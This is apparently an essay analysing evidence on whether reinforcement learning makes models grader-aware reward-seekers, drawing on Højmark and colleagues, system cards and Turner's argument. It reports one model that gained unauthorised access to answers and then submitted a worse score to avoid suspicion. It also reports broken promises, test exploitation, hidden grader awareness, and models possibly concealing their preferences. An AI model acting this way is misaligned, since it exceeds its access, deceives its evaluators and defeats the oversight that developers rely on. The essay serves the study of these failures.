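Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, describes a more revealing case. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A blind search for high scores would have kept the perfect answer. Giving up points makes sense only for a system that has some representation of a person who might investigate the score. In this case, the model had information about its evaluator, was able to use it, and was willing to act against what the evaluator wanted.

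Models don't always mention in their written reasoning that they recognise they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward during training.

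The last result is informative because if removing the representation lowers the reward, the model was using it to score higher. Recognising a test could be a harmless by-product of general knowledge, but using that recognition to score higher is the kind of advantage that the theories of trait selection require. This doesn't establish that the higher scores harmed anyone, because knowing what a grader checks can also help a model do the work properly.

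### What the evidence means for Turner's claim

The o3 results count against Turner's prediction, but they fit much of his argument. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced a model whose behaviour often followed its grader, though nobody designed it to. Yet the early checkpoint's behaviour depended much less on its beliefs about the grader, even though OpenAI had also trained it to score well, and Olmo 3 showed no measurable change. So optimising a model against a grader doesn't automatically make the model aim at that grader.

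Højmark and colleagues also measured something milder than the search for errors that Turner described, such as a model using single quotation marks because the grader rewards them. The broken promises are closer to Turner's worry, since the model acted against what it believed its developers wanted. But even those experiments don't show o3 searching for a plan that the grader would badly overrate.

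His argument is less reassuring if designers can't choose which kind of system they get. Both kinds can score equally well in training, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that continued training can move a model from one kind towards the other.

These results don't show what happens after safety training, which the o3 checkpoints hadn't received. Safety training might weaken a model's tendency to act on what it thinks its grader rewards, or it might leave that tendency intact and teach the model that graders reward good behaviour. The two outcomes could look similar. In the promise-keeping experiment, the belief that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to reduce the late checkpoint's broken promises to 9%, and a developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model had become honest.

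Some early evidence supports the less reassuring possibility. According to Højmark and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and others found that training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong proxy is to train it on cases where the proxy and the goal conflict. This may fail with a reward-seeker, because it will score well on the new cases too if it correctly guesses what the grader wants.

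However, some recent models exploit tests much less than earlier ones did, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the benchmark audit by Luo and colleagues. The newer models may give less weight to their scores, or they may predict that graders will penalise cheating.

Researchers could try to separate these explanations by running the contrastive test on the same model before and after safety training. If the training changed the model's priorities, its honesty should depend less on what it believes the grader rewards. If the training changed only the model's beliefs about graders, new documents should be able to bring the dishonesty back. But the test works only if the model accepts the implanted beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models may notice the attempt to change their beliefs and hide their real preferences.
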